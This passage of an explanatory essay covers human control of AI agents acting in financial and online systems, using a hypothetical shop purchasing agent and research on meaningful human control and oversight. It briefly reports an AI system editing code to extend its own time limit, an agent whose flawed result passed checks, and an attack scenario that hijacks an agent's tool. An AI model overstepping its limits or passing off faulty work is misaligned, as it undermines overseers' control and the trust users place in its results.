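# Human control of AI agents that act on the internet and in financial systems

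## How AI agents act in outside systems

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a goal by choosing and taking a series of actions through software tools, such as a web browser, an email account, a code editor or a connection to a bank. Companies use agents to write software, answer customers, buy goods and trade. Much of this work happens in outside systems, meaning websites, accounts, markets, payment networks and databases beyond the agent's own workspace. Human control of agents covers setting limits on them, noticing and stopping mistakes, and determining who is responsible for the results.

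Control was a smaller problem when AI models only produced text, because a person had to read the answer and act on it before anything else happened. Agents can act without waiting for a person.

### The agent loop

Nearly every agent runs on the same short cycle. Zhu and Cai (2026), in *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems*, trace it to early methods such as ReAct, in which a language model alternated written reasoning with actions and with observations of what each action had done. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the cycle as it runs in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. An invented purchasing agent for an online shop would go through the same steps:

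1. The shop's purchasing manager sets a goal, say to keep every product in stock at the lowest price. A program around the model, which engineers call the harness, combines this instruction with a list of the available tools into one text, the prompt.
2. The model works out a plan from the prompt. It may write the plan down (Codex has a tool for this), but the plan is only more text, and the model can revise it at any later step.
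3. The model produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a request to run a particular tool with particular inputs, such as a search for the stock level of one item.
4. The harness runs the tool and adds the result to the end of the prompt.
5. The harness sends the longer prompt back to the model, which produces its next step in the light of the result. When the model writes a message instead of another tool call, the turn ends and the user can reply.

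The model does not act on a bank account directly. It outputs text, and the harness turns that text into an action, so ordinary software stands between each choice and its effect. The cycle has no fixed length. Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, and its main output is often the changes it made along the way. The purchasing agent might finish with the message "Reordered 12 items", by which time the shop has already paid for them.

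### From answers to actions

Suppose a shop manager asks a chatbot to draft an email to a supplier, and the draft gives the wrong price. The manager corrects the price before sending the email, so the error has no effect. If the same model can use the shop's email account, it can send the wrong price to the supplier before the manager sees it.

The agent-world coupling has changed, meaning the standing connections through which an agent reads and changes outside systems. The purchasing agent is connected to a stock database, an email account, the shop's website and a payment account. Some uses of these connections are harmless, such as looking up a price or drafting an order. A consequential action is one that changes an outside system, such as sending an email or making a payment.

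An AI agent can be more tightly coupled to outside systems without being a more capable model. Zhu and Cai separate three things that people often conflate as "autonomy": the authority a person has delegated to the system, how long its goals and permissions persist, and how directly its actions affect the world. A weak model can hold broad credentials even when a stronger one holds none. The size of an action is also a poor guide to its effects, since one short request to a live bank can matter more than hours of activity in a simulator that its operators can reset.

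The second large difference from a chatbot is persistence, since an agent can start work without waiting for a message. *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, describes agents that wake when a scheduled task comes due or another program sends a notification. The agent works for a while, saves what it will need later and stops until the next event or timer, and this cycle repeats indefinitely. It seems "always on" to the user because work gets done while they are away, although the agent does not run continuously. Persistence also brings faults that a conversation does not have. Anthropic warns that two events arriving together can start competing runs, which in a shop could mean the same order is placed twice.

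*Long-horizon agents and durable execution* (Prakash, 2026) describes a similar agent making one purchase for a manufacturer. When stock of a part falls below its reserve level, the agent collects quotes, chooses a supplier and waits two days for a manager to approve the price. It then places the order and waits three more weeks for the goods. The agent works in short bursts between long waits, and during those waits the supplier may raise the price, ask a question or fail to answer. The circumstances in which the manager approved the purchase may therefore change before the agent completes it.

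### Who holds part of the control

No single party fully controls such a purchase. The user, here the shop's purchasing manager, gives the agent its tasks. The deployer, here the shop, is the person or firm that puts the agent to work and gives it its access. In a small business, the user and deployer may be the same person. The model provider runs the model and can refuse requests or cut off service. A platform hosts the website or email account in which the agent works and can suspend the account. The payment network, made up of the banks and card companies that move the money, can decline a payment. The counterparty, here the supplier, can question a strange order before shipping it.

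AI companies and banks each see only part of what an agent does. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) drew on a sample of nearly a million tool calls that customers' agents made with Claude, but the company could not reliably tell which requests belonged to the same run of an agent. When Claude had ordered cryptocurrency trades, Anthropic could not determine whether they went through. A bank, by contrast, sees a $300 payment to a familiar supplier but not the instruction that led to it.

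In *The Internet Was Built For Human Agency*, Komaitis and Chowdhury (2026) describe AI agents using the principal-agent framework, which social scientists apply to brokers and elected officials. The human remains the principal, and the software exercises authority that the human has delegated. Anyone dealing with the software then needs to know whom it acts for, what that person authorised and for how long. This gets harder to establish as authority passes through a chain of agents, platforms and tools. Komaitis and Chowdhury see the main risk as people granting ever more consequential permissions, and are much less concerned about machines developing intentions of their own.

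An agent can affect people who have not delegated anything to it. For example, a customer who buys from a shop at a price the agent set by mistake is neither the agent's user nor its deployer. Zhu and Cai therefore distinguish these people from the delegator, and argue that they need their own channels for notice, complaint and remedy.

### In, on and out of the loop

The common shorthand for a person's place in an automated process is "in", "on" or "out of" the loop. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), a report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, defined these terms for robotic weapons. With a human in the loop, the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, it can do both by itself, but an operator oversees it and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it can do both without any human input or interaction.

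In the shop, the manager is in the loop if each payment needs approval, on the loop if payments go out without approval while the manager watches and can stop them, and out of the loop if nobody is watching. But usage varies. Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out that the US Defense Department's term "autonomous weapon system" also covered weapons under human supervision, so a weapon could have a human on the loop and still count as autonomous. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, grants that the loop phrases appeal because they express a complicated relationship simply, but argues for meaningful human control as the department's standard.

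In its study of tool calls, Anthropic estimated that 73 percent appeared to have a human in the loop in some way. A model classified the calls, and manual checks showed that it sometimes labeled a call as having human involvement when there was none, so the figure is best read as an upper bound. Even a correct count would not show what the human did, because someone who typed the first instruction and someone who checked the bank details both count as involved.

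*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) gives a finer scale. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to operate without its user, and names each level after the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | Who does the work | Control the user keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and drives the work; the agent helps on request | Full control of the workflow |
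| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and carry out tasks, often in parallel | Can edit the plan and take over the agent's work at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and acts, and asks for advice and preferences | Can pause the agent and request changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | The agent works alone until it meets an obstacle or an action that needs permission | Can supply what is missing, and allow or refuse |
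| 5 | Observer | The agent makes all the decisions | Can read a log and press an emergency off-switch |

At level 3 the purchasing agent might ask the manager what matters most in a supplier. At level 4 it has already picked the supplier and needs only the manager's approval. Feng, McDonald and Zhang worry that a disengaged user may approve without reading. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 percent of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Feng, McDonald and Zhang also note that an agent may not reliably recognise which of its actions are consequential enough to need approval. They say the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases, with exceptions such as an agent in a closed environment whose actions cannot reach the outside world.

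They mainly argue that the level of autonomy is a design decision, so a developer can build the same model with the same tools to run at any of the five levels. They distinguish autonomy from agency, which they define as the capacity to form an intention and carry it out. An agent that runs all day in the background with only a calculator has high autonomy and little agency, while one that has many tools but keeps asking for feedback has low autonomy and high agency. A deployer can therefore adjust what the agent is able to do separately from the role the person plays.

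In use, though, an agent's level of autonomy drifts from the one it was designed to have. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it run with full automatic approval in about 20 percent of sessions, and that the share passed 40 percent among users who had run 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, so they had not simply stopped watching. The company concluded that the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent has in practice. For an agent that works around the clock, autonomy also depends on the time of day. The purchasing agent may be at level 4 in the afternoon, when the manager is at a desk, and close to level 5 at three in the morning, because the manager has gone home, without anyone having to decide on the change.

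### Too fast to interrupt

Figures on how long agents work unattended come mostly from programming, where people adopted them first. Anthropic measured the time from when Claude Code starts working to when it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median was about 45 seconds, while the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. In August 2026 the company changed the default so that a second AI system, instead of the user, checks each action. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default, but it gives no baseline in minutes, so this figure can't be added to the earlier series. In one case, an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and it ran until 5 a.m.

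The worry about machines that outrun their supervisors is much older. The MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener (1960) argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, that a machine can escape effective control just by being faster than people, even if it is no cleverer. People might eventually understand such a machine, he wrote, but only long after it had completed its task, when their criticism could no longer help. He compared these people to a driver who reacts to what he sees only after the car has hit the wall. He was thinking of programs that had learned to beat their own programmers at checkers, and of automated war.

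Being able to stop a machine is not enough, because a person also needs to know when to stop it. Wiener compared this problem to ataxia, in which a patient's muscles may work perfectly well but send back no sense of their position, so the patient cannot stand. He also gave the example of a bottle factory with a program designed to maximize productivity. The factory bankrupts its owner with unsalable bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. Nothing in the factory moves especially fast, and the owner could have shut it down on any day of those six months, but he did not know he needed to.

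Wiener warned that if people start a machine whose action is "so fast and irrevocable" that they cannot get the data to intervene before it is complete, they had better be quite sure that the purpose they gave it is the one they want. A shop that tells its agent to find the lowest price cannot always be sure of that, because the lowest price may come from a supplier who never delivers, so the shop has to keep the ability to intervene.

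How hard that is depends on the volume of work. The purchasing agent takes 2,400 actions a day around the clock, and 400 of them are consequential:

| Type of action | Number per day | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and drafting | 2,000 | 43 seconds |
| Emails sent | 200 | 7.2 minutes |
| Payments, averaging $300 | 150 | 9.6 minutes |
| Website changes | 50 | 28.8 minutes |
| All actions | 2,400 | 36 seconds |

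Each of the agent's steps is slow enough for a person to follow, unlike those of the machines Wiener had in mind. A manager could watch it for an hour and keep up. Supervision is difficult because the agent runs continuously and its consequential actions are scattered among routine reading and drafting, which make up five of every six actions.

The shop's actions are also harder to reverse than most agent actions. Anthropic judged only 0.8 percent of the tool calls in its sample irreversible, and gave an email to a customer as an example. Software engineering made up nearly half of that sample. By that standard, the purchasing agent's 200 emails alone make 8 percent of its actions irreversible, about ten times the share in Anthropic's sample.

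The payments total $45,000 a day, or $1,875 an hour. A manager who works eight hours a day is away for two thirds of the day. If the staff leave at six on Friday evening and return at nine on Monday morning, the agent runs for 63 hours without them and makes about 394 payments, worth roughly $118,000. The manager could switch the agent off from home at any time that weekend but, like the owner of the bottle factory, would have no reason to.

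## Deciding what meaningful human control requires

An off-switch does not help with a bad payment if the shop's manager doesn't know about it. Campaigners against autonomous weapons faced the same problem more than a decade ago and called what was missing "meaningful human control".

In its policy paper *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36, a British organisation that works on legal limits to weapons, called for international law to require meaningful human control over each individual attack. This was an early use of the phrase. Two years later, Article 36 (2015) explained that "meaningful" control had to be more than a person pressing a button on a computer's instruction. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, complained that others had adopted the phrase without saying what people were supposed to control, which could be the weapon system as a whole, its critical functions or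 each attack. The same ambiguity arises in the shop, where the manager controls the agent as a whole through the off-switch but may have no control over any particular payment.

Governments have not settled what meaningful human control requires for weapons. At a conference in Geneva in November 2026, the United States and Russia opposed a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. According to Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026), states instead gave an expert group two years to draft rules and put off deciding whether the rules will be binding. The International Committee of the Red Cross still calls for binding rules that preserve "meaningful human control".

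### Tracking and tracing

The most developed definition is in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), by Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, two philosophers at Delft. They wanted a definition that engineers could design for, and they derived it from the philosophers Fischer and Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In that theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with agoraphobia may see every reason to go outside and help someone but be unable to, so his process does not respond to reasons. A brainwashed person's process may respond to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's, so the process is not the person's own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat an automated system as part of the process through which people act, and they turn the theory's two requirements into two conditions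 on the system.

They call one condition tracking. The system has to respond to the human reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. They borrow a test for this from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. If a relevant fact P were true, the system would act as P requires, and if P were false, it would not. Their example of a system that fails is an image classifier that learned to tell wolves from huskies. It sorted new photographs correctly, but it did so by detecting snow in the background, which most of the wolf pictures had, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

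A purchasing agent can also be right by accident. Suppose the manager wants reliable suppliers at a low price, the agent always picks the cheapest, and those suppliers have so far delivered, so every order looks correct. The agent would have placed the same orders even if one of those firms had stopped delivering last week, so it is not tracking reliability. A clean record is therefore weak evidence that the agent tracks reliability unless it includes some cases in which the cheapest supplier was the wrong choice.

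Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven leave open whose reasons the system should track. A driverless car should follow the traffic rules set by public authorities, however its owner interprets them. The reasons can also be bad. A commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has meaningful control of it, so the commander is to blame. A system need not handle situations that its designers can prevent. A car that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under control in a lane that cyclists cannot enter. Similarly, if the shop limits its agent to a closed list of suppliers, the agent never has to judge whether an unknown firm is honest.

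The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This person need not be present when something goes wrong. A drunk driver cannot control the car when it crashes, but the responsibility traces back to the decision to drink.

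The same person must have both kinds of understanding, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe how this condition can go unmet even when nobody means any harm. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but think its use is the commanders' responsibility. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do. The same could easily happen in the shop. The contractor who connected the agent knows that it does not compare a supplier's bank details with earlier ones, but regards payments as the manager's responsibility. The manager accepts that responsibility but assumes that the agent checks the details.

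Tracing is demanding for whoever is in charge. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon's list of what a general would have to weigh before sending out an autonomous weapon, including whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether staff could deactivate it immediately, and whether the enemy could tamper with its software. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven doubt that commanders can do all this just because a procedure requires it.

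### Why approval is neither necessary nor enough

Some participants in the weapons debate, including the philosopher Peter Asaro, insist that a human operator must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. This view is attractive because someone looking at the current situation may notice something nobody planned for. Roorda replied that commanders keep enough control if they follow a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they release the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that a person can be in control without being close to the action in time or space. But they disagree that existing procedures will be enough for any future weapon, and they think current robots attacking without supervision on a modern battlefield would not be under meaningful control. In their view, whether existing procedures are enough depends on the system and where people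 use it.

Both conditions can hold in the shop without anyone approving payments. Suppose the manager picks 20 suppliers, confirms their bank details by phone, and has software outside the agent enforce a maximum price and quantity for each product. The manager also tests the agent on cases where it should not buy, and accepts responsibility for any mistakes. The agent can then make its 150 payments a day unattended, and they will follow the manager's reasons as long as conditions stay roughly the same.

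Suppose the shop skips all this and has a clerk approve every payment on a screen that shows only the supplier's name and the amount. The clerk would still approve a payment with the wrong account number, so the approval adds nothing to tracking. It adds nothing to tracing either, because the clerk does not know how the agent chooses suppliers. This would be true even if the clerk read every request carefully, which people seldom do.

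### Control and oversight

Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, distinguish control from oversight. A manager who sets a price limit exercises control, and a bookkeeper who reviews the payments on Monday exercises oversight. Control is operational, works before or during an action, and aims to prevent failures. Oversight either happens afterwards or is part of governance, and it mostly finds failures, repairs them or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. Audits, appeals and liability are forms of oversight. Watching an agent while it runs is also oversight, but stopping it in response is control. Manheim and Homewood's main point about the relationship is that oversight cannot prevent anything by itself. An alarm for unusual payments, for example, is useless unless someone can hold the payment.

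Manheim and Homewood also explain when each method will fail. Human intervention fails whenever harm occurs before a person can understand the situation and react. For example, a person cannot supervise a car's fuel injection as it happens, so engineers build limits into it in advance. Such limits avoid the problem of reaction time, but their designers have to know the system and the conditions it will meet. Manheim and Homewood think adequate controls cannot currently be designed if the context changes or the range of possible actions is open-ended, so they accept that some deployments may have no adequate supervision. Whoever deploys a system should have to argue that the chosen method is sufficient for each risk, rather than just saying that there is a human in the loop.

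They suggest that deployers with no better measure of supervision use a crude one, multiplying coverage, detection and remediation. Suppose the bookkeeper checks a third of the payments, spots 60 percent of the wrong ones among them, and gets the money back in half of those cases. The shop then corrects one wrong payment in ten (⅓ × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.1). Doubling the bookkeeper's hours to cover two thirds of the payments would raise that to two in ten. Even a bookkeeper who checked every payment and spotted every error would correct only half of them, because the money from the other half can't be recovered.

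### Supervising agents in a biology laboratory

How hard the bookkeeper's job can be is clear from fieldwork by Passi and Singh, in *The Oversight Fallacy*, which the research institute Data & Society published in July 2026. They followed a team of biologists and computer scientists who were testing coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on ordinary laboratory tasks. Passi and Singh group the work of supervision into three practices: auditing after a run, monitoring during it, and steering, which means setting the agent's task and limits beforehand. (They call all three oversight, although steering is control in Manheim and Homewood's terms.)

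One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved when a small light was on and when it was off. The agent should have computed an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies. The numbers it submitted fell within the permitted error and would have passed. The team discovered only by reviewing its steps that it had used a single fly to represent the whole group, and that this fly happened to move at about the average speed. The problem is the same as in the example of the husky in the snow, and checking the output could not have revealed it.

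Checking an agent's steps is slow, however. Passi and Singh cite a study in which Magentic-One, a system of five cooperating agents, had to find which two US presidents' birthplaces lie farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages to answer, and the log was 7,230 words long.

A better-chosen view can save some of that reading. For a task about how flies walk, the lead researcher plotted the positions of the left and right front legs, which should alternate, so a glance at the plot shows whether something has gone badly wrong. But the plot can still look plausible when every label is attached to the wrong video frame, which can happen if an agent overlooks that one of the laboratory's programming languages counts from zero and another from one. Passi and Singh present the plot as an example of monitoring, but the team did not watch the agents continuously, so the fieldwork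 is better evidence about auditing than about catching an agent's errors as they happen.

Steering raised a different problem, which was how much detail to put in the prompt. A short prompt with the goal and the data left the agent to make its own assumptions about method. The project's supervisor worried that a long one spelling out the intermediate steps would "smuggle a solution" into the task, so that the agent only had to assemble it. A deployer who wants the job done may not mind that, but writing out every step takes up much of the time that delegation was supposed to save.

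From this work Passi and Singh derive four conditions for effective supervision:

- knowledge of what the agent can do and how it tends to fail
- observation of what it is actually doing, including the steps between
- control over its tools, data and permissions
- timely intervention when something goes wrong

Intervention depends on the other three, as it did in Wiener's bottle factory. Passi and Singh found that companies building agents put the most effort into intervention and the least into knowledge and observation, partly because a confirmation prompt is much easier to build than a readable account of what an agent has done.

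Passi and Singh studied benchmark tasks, where a mistake means running the task again, and they did not measure how often such mistakes occur. Their cases are good evidence that output can look correct when the process behind it is faulty, but weaker evidence about how supervision works when a payment leaves the account within seconds.

### A working test

Together, these accounts suggest that human control is meaningful when people can understand, influence and answer for what a system does, and are not merely present. To check whether an organization has this control, someone can ask, for each class of consequential action, who could have changed the outcome and what information, time, authority and means they had.

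The "who" has to be a particular person or body, because tracing fails when everyone assumes somebody else is responsible. The information covers what Passi and Singh call knowledge and observation. The person needs enough time to understand and react before the action takes effect, because after that they can only review it. Authority and means are separate because people often have one without the other. A night clerk may know the bank's phone number but have no permission to hold a payment, while a manager with full permission may be on a plane and unable to contact the bank.

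For example, at 2 a.m. on Saturday the agent might receive a $300 invoice from the shop's usual packaging supplier, listing a new account number that belongs to someone else. The shop could have arranged human control of the payment in either of two ways.

| | A clerk approves every payment | The manager allows payments only to confirmed accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Who could change the outcome? | The night clerk, in name | The manager |
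| With what information? | Supplier's name and amount | The invoice, the old account number and the new one |
| In how much time? | About a minute | 55 hours, until 9 a.m. on Monday |
| With what authority and means? | Can refuse, but may not contact suppliers | Can phone the supplier, correct the number or cancel |
| Likely result | The money goes to the wrong account | The payment waits |

The clerk is in the loop for every payment but could have stopped this one only by luck. The manager was asleep but still had control over it, because software held the payment when the account number did not match the one on file. The drawback is that a supplier who really has changed banks gets paid on Monday instead of Saturday.

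But the answers change if the same payment has a different fault. If the account number is right but the shop doesn't need the packaging, the payment passes the check against the confirmed list, and the first person able to notice may be the bookkeeper on Monday. The shop then has oversight of unnecessary purchases but no control over them. It might accept this at $300, or it might have the software compare each order with recent sales. A shop therefore has to answer these questions separately for each kind of action and each kind of fault.

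### The overseer who absorbs the blame

Suppose the clerk approves the bad payment and the shop loses the money. The record shows the clerk's name next to "approved". In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. The term comes from the part of a car that takes the force of a crash to protect the driver. A moral crumple zone protects the reputation of the technology.

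One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 and killed all 228 people on board. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, so the automation handed control to the pilots. Two of the three had spent most of their flying hours monitoring automated systems. One wrongly pulled the nose up, and the aircraft stalled. At the steepest angles, the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so the warning started again each time a pilot correctly lowered the nose. American headlines focused on the pilots. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but had not yet replaced those on this aircraft. Elish does not deny that the pilots made mistakes, but she objects that aviation spread control across people and machines and left the responsibility with the pilot.

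The operator does not always get the blame. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose, and the manufacturer was blamed. Elish points out that the technicians could not have known about the fault, and that investigators had spent months on it before the public heard about it.

This is a serious objection to putting a human in the loop, since a company can appoint an overseer mainly to have someone to blame. But I don't think it applies to meaningful control, because a crumple zone is a person who is answerable for an outcome they can't understand or influence.

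The shop can apply the working test to the clerk before anything goes wrong. If the clerk fails, the shop can show the clerk the account numbers and allow time for a phone call, or stop counting the clerk as a safeguard and hold the people who chose the arrangement responsible. Passi and Singh likewise want organisations to specify in advance who can halt an agent, revoke its credentials or demand a rerun, and to give those people the time and training to do it.

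Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also place a duty on the overseer. A pilot should check before take-off that the cockpit will let them do what they may have to do, and its designers should make that check possible. None of this guarantees fair treatment after an accident, whatever the law says about who must oversee what. The manager who approved the limits could still be blamed for an accident even if the contractor never explained them.

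### Whether to build fully autonomous agents

One response to the many ways supervision can fail is to avoid building agents that leave people without control. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents on five levels by how much the model decides. At the fourth level, people decide which functions exist, and the system decides which to use, when and how. The purchasing agent belongs at this level. At the fifth, the model writes and runs new code, and the paper lists the system alone as in control.

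Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk grows with each level of autonomy. Models make errors, and errors compound over many steps. Up to the fourth level, developers can still contain the damage because they control the code an agent can reach and can, for example, block contact with third parties. An agent that writes its own code may open a route that nobody foresaw. Mitchell and colleagues see no clear benefit from full autonomy that would offset this risk, and they prefer semi-autonomous agents that remain under some human control. They recall that in 1980 computers falsely reported more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and that people discovered the mistake by comparing different warning systems.

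Others think that design and limits can provide enough control even when nobody intervenes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that a highly autonomous system could remain under meaningful control if technology and institutions improve and its use is suitably restricted. Manheim and Homewood note that setting limits in advance is sometimes the only workable method, because the system is too fast for human review or the review is too expensive. The 1980 false alarm does not really count against this view. People caught it because they had independent information and the authority to act on it, and the night clerk has neither.

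The two sides are closer than the titles suggest, and disagree mostly about whether constraints will hold once an agent can write code. Mitchell and colleagues define full autonomy as writing and running code "beyond predefined constraints". That would seem to exempt a coding agent confined to a sealed environment, but their scale puts any model that creates and runs new code at the top. Manheim and Homewood doubt that anyone can yet design adequate limits for an agent with an open-ended range of actions.

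Meaningful human control depends partly on where an agent's limits are kept. Passi and Singh describe tests of The AI Scientist, Sakana AI's 2024 system for automating research. When its experiments ran over the time limit, it tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of making the experiments faster. It could try this because the limit was in code it could change. A spending cap that a shop sets at its bank, under a password the agent does not have, is much harder for the agent to change.

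## Mapping where people can intervene

A spending cap at the bank protects only the account it covers, so the purchasing agent could still spend money if it can use a credit card saved in the shop's web browser. The shop has to know what the agent can access before deciding who should be able to stop it.

### Listing the connections

The list should start from credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that let software into an outside system. The agent's instructions describe what the shop wants it to do, but its credentials determine what it can do. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners handle agents' permissions, recommends that tools make this difference visible. The shop can also do it by hand:

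1. List every credential the agent's harness can use, including any website where a member of staff has stayed logged in on the same computer.
2. Look in each outside system's own settings to see what the credential permits, and write next to it what the shop wants the agent to do there.
3. Find out how fast the system will accept the agent's actions.
4. List the people whom a change would affect, including those who have never dealt with the agent.
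5. Find out whether anyone can reverse each kind of change, and who that is.
6. Note when the credential expires and who can cancel it.

For the purchasing agent, the main entries might look like this:

| Outside system | Credential | What the agent can change | Normal use per day | Who else is affected | Can the shop reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock database | Key that can read and edit | Stock counts, suppliers' details | Reading only | Staff who rely on the records | Yes, from a backup |
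| Email account | Password to the shared mailbox | Can send and delete messages | 200 emails | Suppliers and customers | No, but it can send a correction |
| Website | Administrator's log-in | Prices, product pages, notices | 50 changes | Customers and manufacturers | It can restore the page, but people may have acted on it |
| Payment account | Key that can pay anyone | The shop's balance | 150 payments, $45,000 | Anyone the shop can then no longer pay | Often, but only for a short time |

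The manager might have left out the stock database because the agent only looks things up there, but the agent's key can also edit records. If the shop keeps its suppliers' confirmed bank details in that database, the agent could change the account numbers used to check its payments.

An agent could also send far more money in an hour than the shop normally does. The shop needs about six payments an hour, worth $1,875. If the bank accepts a payment every two seconds, an agent stuck in a loop could send 1,800 payments an hour, worth $540,000, or as much of that as the account holds.

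An outside system may need two entries in the map, one for its API and one for its website. Zhu and Cai compare agents that use an API, a connection built for software, with agents that operate a website by mouse and keyboard. An API request names the operation and its inputs, so the receiving service can check them. An agent using a website can reach almost anything a person could, but its intentions are harder to check. Zhu and Cai warn that if an agent switches to the website whenever the API fails, it can bypass the controls unless the same rules cover both.

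The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five other national cybersecurity agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain, uses an invented scenario to show what can happen when an organisation checks permissions only once. To save trouble, a firm gives a procurement agent broad access to its finances, email and contracts, and other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, inherits the agent's access, and alters contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action. The guidance concludes that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which probably already rules out an agent that spends $45,000 a day.

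### Following a payment and a post

The list covers what the agent can change, but not when someone could stop a particular change. To find that out, the shop has to follow an action from beginning to end. For example, a $300 payment for packaging passes through a gateway, software the shop puts between the agent and the bank to check each request and hold it if necessary. The payment ends in settlement, when the money reaches the supplier's bank and the shop can no longer simply cancel.

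The other example is a public post. A manufacturer emails the shop that it has withdrawn a kettle, meaning that a newer model has replaced it. The agent misunderstands and publishes a notice on the shop's website that the kettle is unsafe.

| Step | Who can intervene | What they can see | How long they have |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payment: goal | Purchasing manager | The instruction and the budget, but no particular order | Hours or days before the agent starts |
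| Payment: plan | Manager, if the harness displays the plan | The supplier and quantity the agent has in mind, which may still change | Seconds, unless the agent has to wait |
| Payment: tool call | Contractor who maintains the harness, through rules written beforehand; model provider | The account number, the amount and the text that led to them | Under a second, unless the harness pauses |
| Payment: gateway | Whoever the shop has named to review held payments | The request, the invoice and the confirmed account number | As long as the shop chooses |
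| Payment: bank | The bank's fraud staff and software; the manager, by phone | Payer, payee, amount and earlier payments, but not the reason for the order | Seconds to a day or more, depending on the type of payment |
| Payment: settlement | Supplier, who can return the money; the banks, in some cases of fraud | The supplier sees the order and invoice | Varies, with no guarantee of success |
| Payment: record | Bookkeeper | The payment, the invoice and the agent's log | Too late for this payment, but in time to prevent another |
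| Post: goal | Manager | The kinds of notice the agent may publish | Hours or days |
| Post: gateway | Whoever the shop has named to review drafts | The notice and the manufacturer's email | As long as the shop chooses |
| Post: publication | Host's automatic filters, if it has any | The text, but not whether it is true | A moment |
| Post: afterwards | Manager or host | The notice and any complaints | Can delete it at any time, but people have already read it |

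The people with the most information about the payment often have the least time to intervene. Everything the agent has read is available in the harness, but only for an instant. The bookkeeper can review the whole file without a time limit, but only after the money has gone. The gateway is the only place where a person can have both the information and the time to intervene, and only because the shop has decided to hold the payment there.

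Even at the gateway, control depends on what the screen displays. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that someone who is asked to "allow this action?" cannot see what authority they are lending. For example, a request to log in to a supplier's website may look routine, but approving it also lets the agent order on the shop's credit. The paper also argues that a single consent screen at the start is not sufficient oversight, because the person must be able to intervene during the work.

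No outside party like the bank handles the post between the agent's decision and its effect, so the last good opportunity to intervene is at the shop's own gateway. As Zhu and Cai point out, a post changes other people's environment as soon as it appears. A customer may throw away a good kettle, and the manufacturer may lose sales. If the website copies its notices to the shop's social media page, deleting the original may leave the copy in place.

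### Why each point needs a name

The people in the table also want different things. The bank wants to prevent fraud, so it has little reason to block payment to a genuine supplier for boxes that nobody needs. The supplier may notice that the order is ten times the usual size but makes money by filling it. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Infrastructure for AI Agents* that AI companies may hesitate to let users limit activities that earn the companies money, such as making transactions or viewing advertisements. They also expect some merchants to resist reversible orders, which make demand harder to predict.

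Liability changes these interests. In *AI Agents & Agency in the Internet Ecosystem*, Tang and Saadé (2026) expect platforms to restrict agents severely if platforms are responsible for harm, and deployers to adopt agents cautiously if deployers are responsible. If nobody knows who is responsible, firms may put off using agents, and victims may have no recourse.

"A human is in control" could therefore refer to half a dozen people, so the shop should name a person for each intervention point it relies on, along with the hours that person covers and a deputy. If nobody looks at plans at three in the morning, the plan is not an intervention point at that hour. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) similarly argues that records cannot support meaningful oversight or decisions about liability unless they establish who controlled each part of the work, what evidence that person had and when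 they could have intervened.

### Infrastructure outside the agent

The shop can build its own gateway, but it cannot make a supplier's website recognise its agent or give a stranger a way to complain. For this purpose, Chan and colleagues propose agent infrastructure, which consists of shared technical systems and protocols outside the agent that influence how it interacts with the world. They compare it to traffic lights and speed cameras, whereas training the model is more like teaching someone to drive. The infrastructure has three functions.

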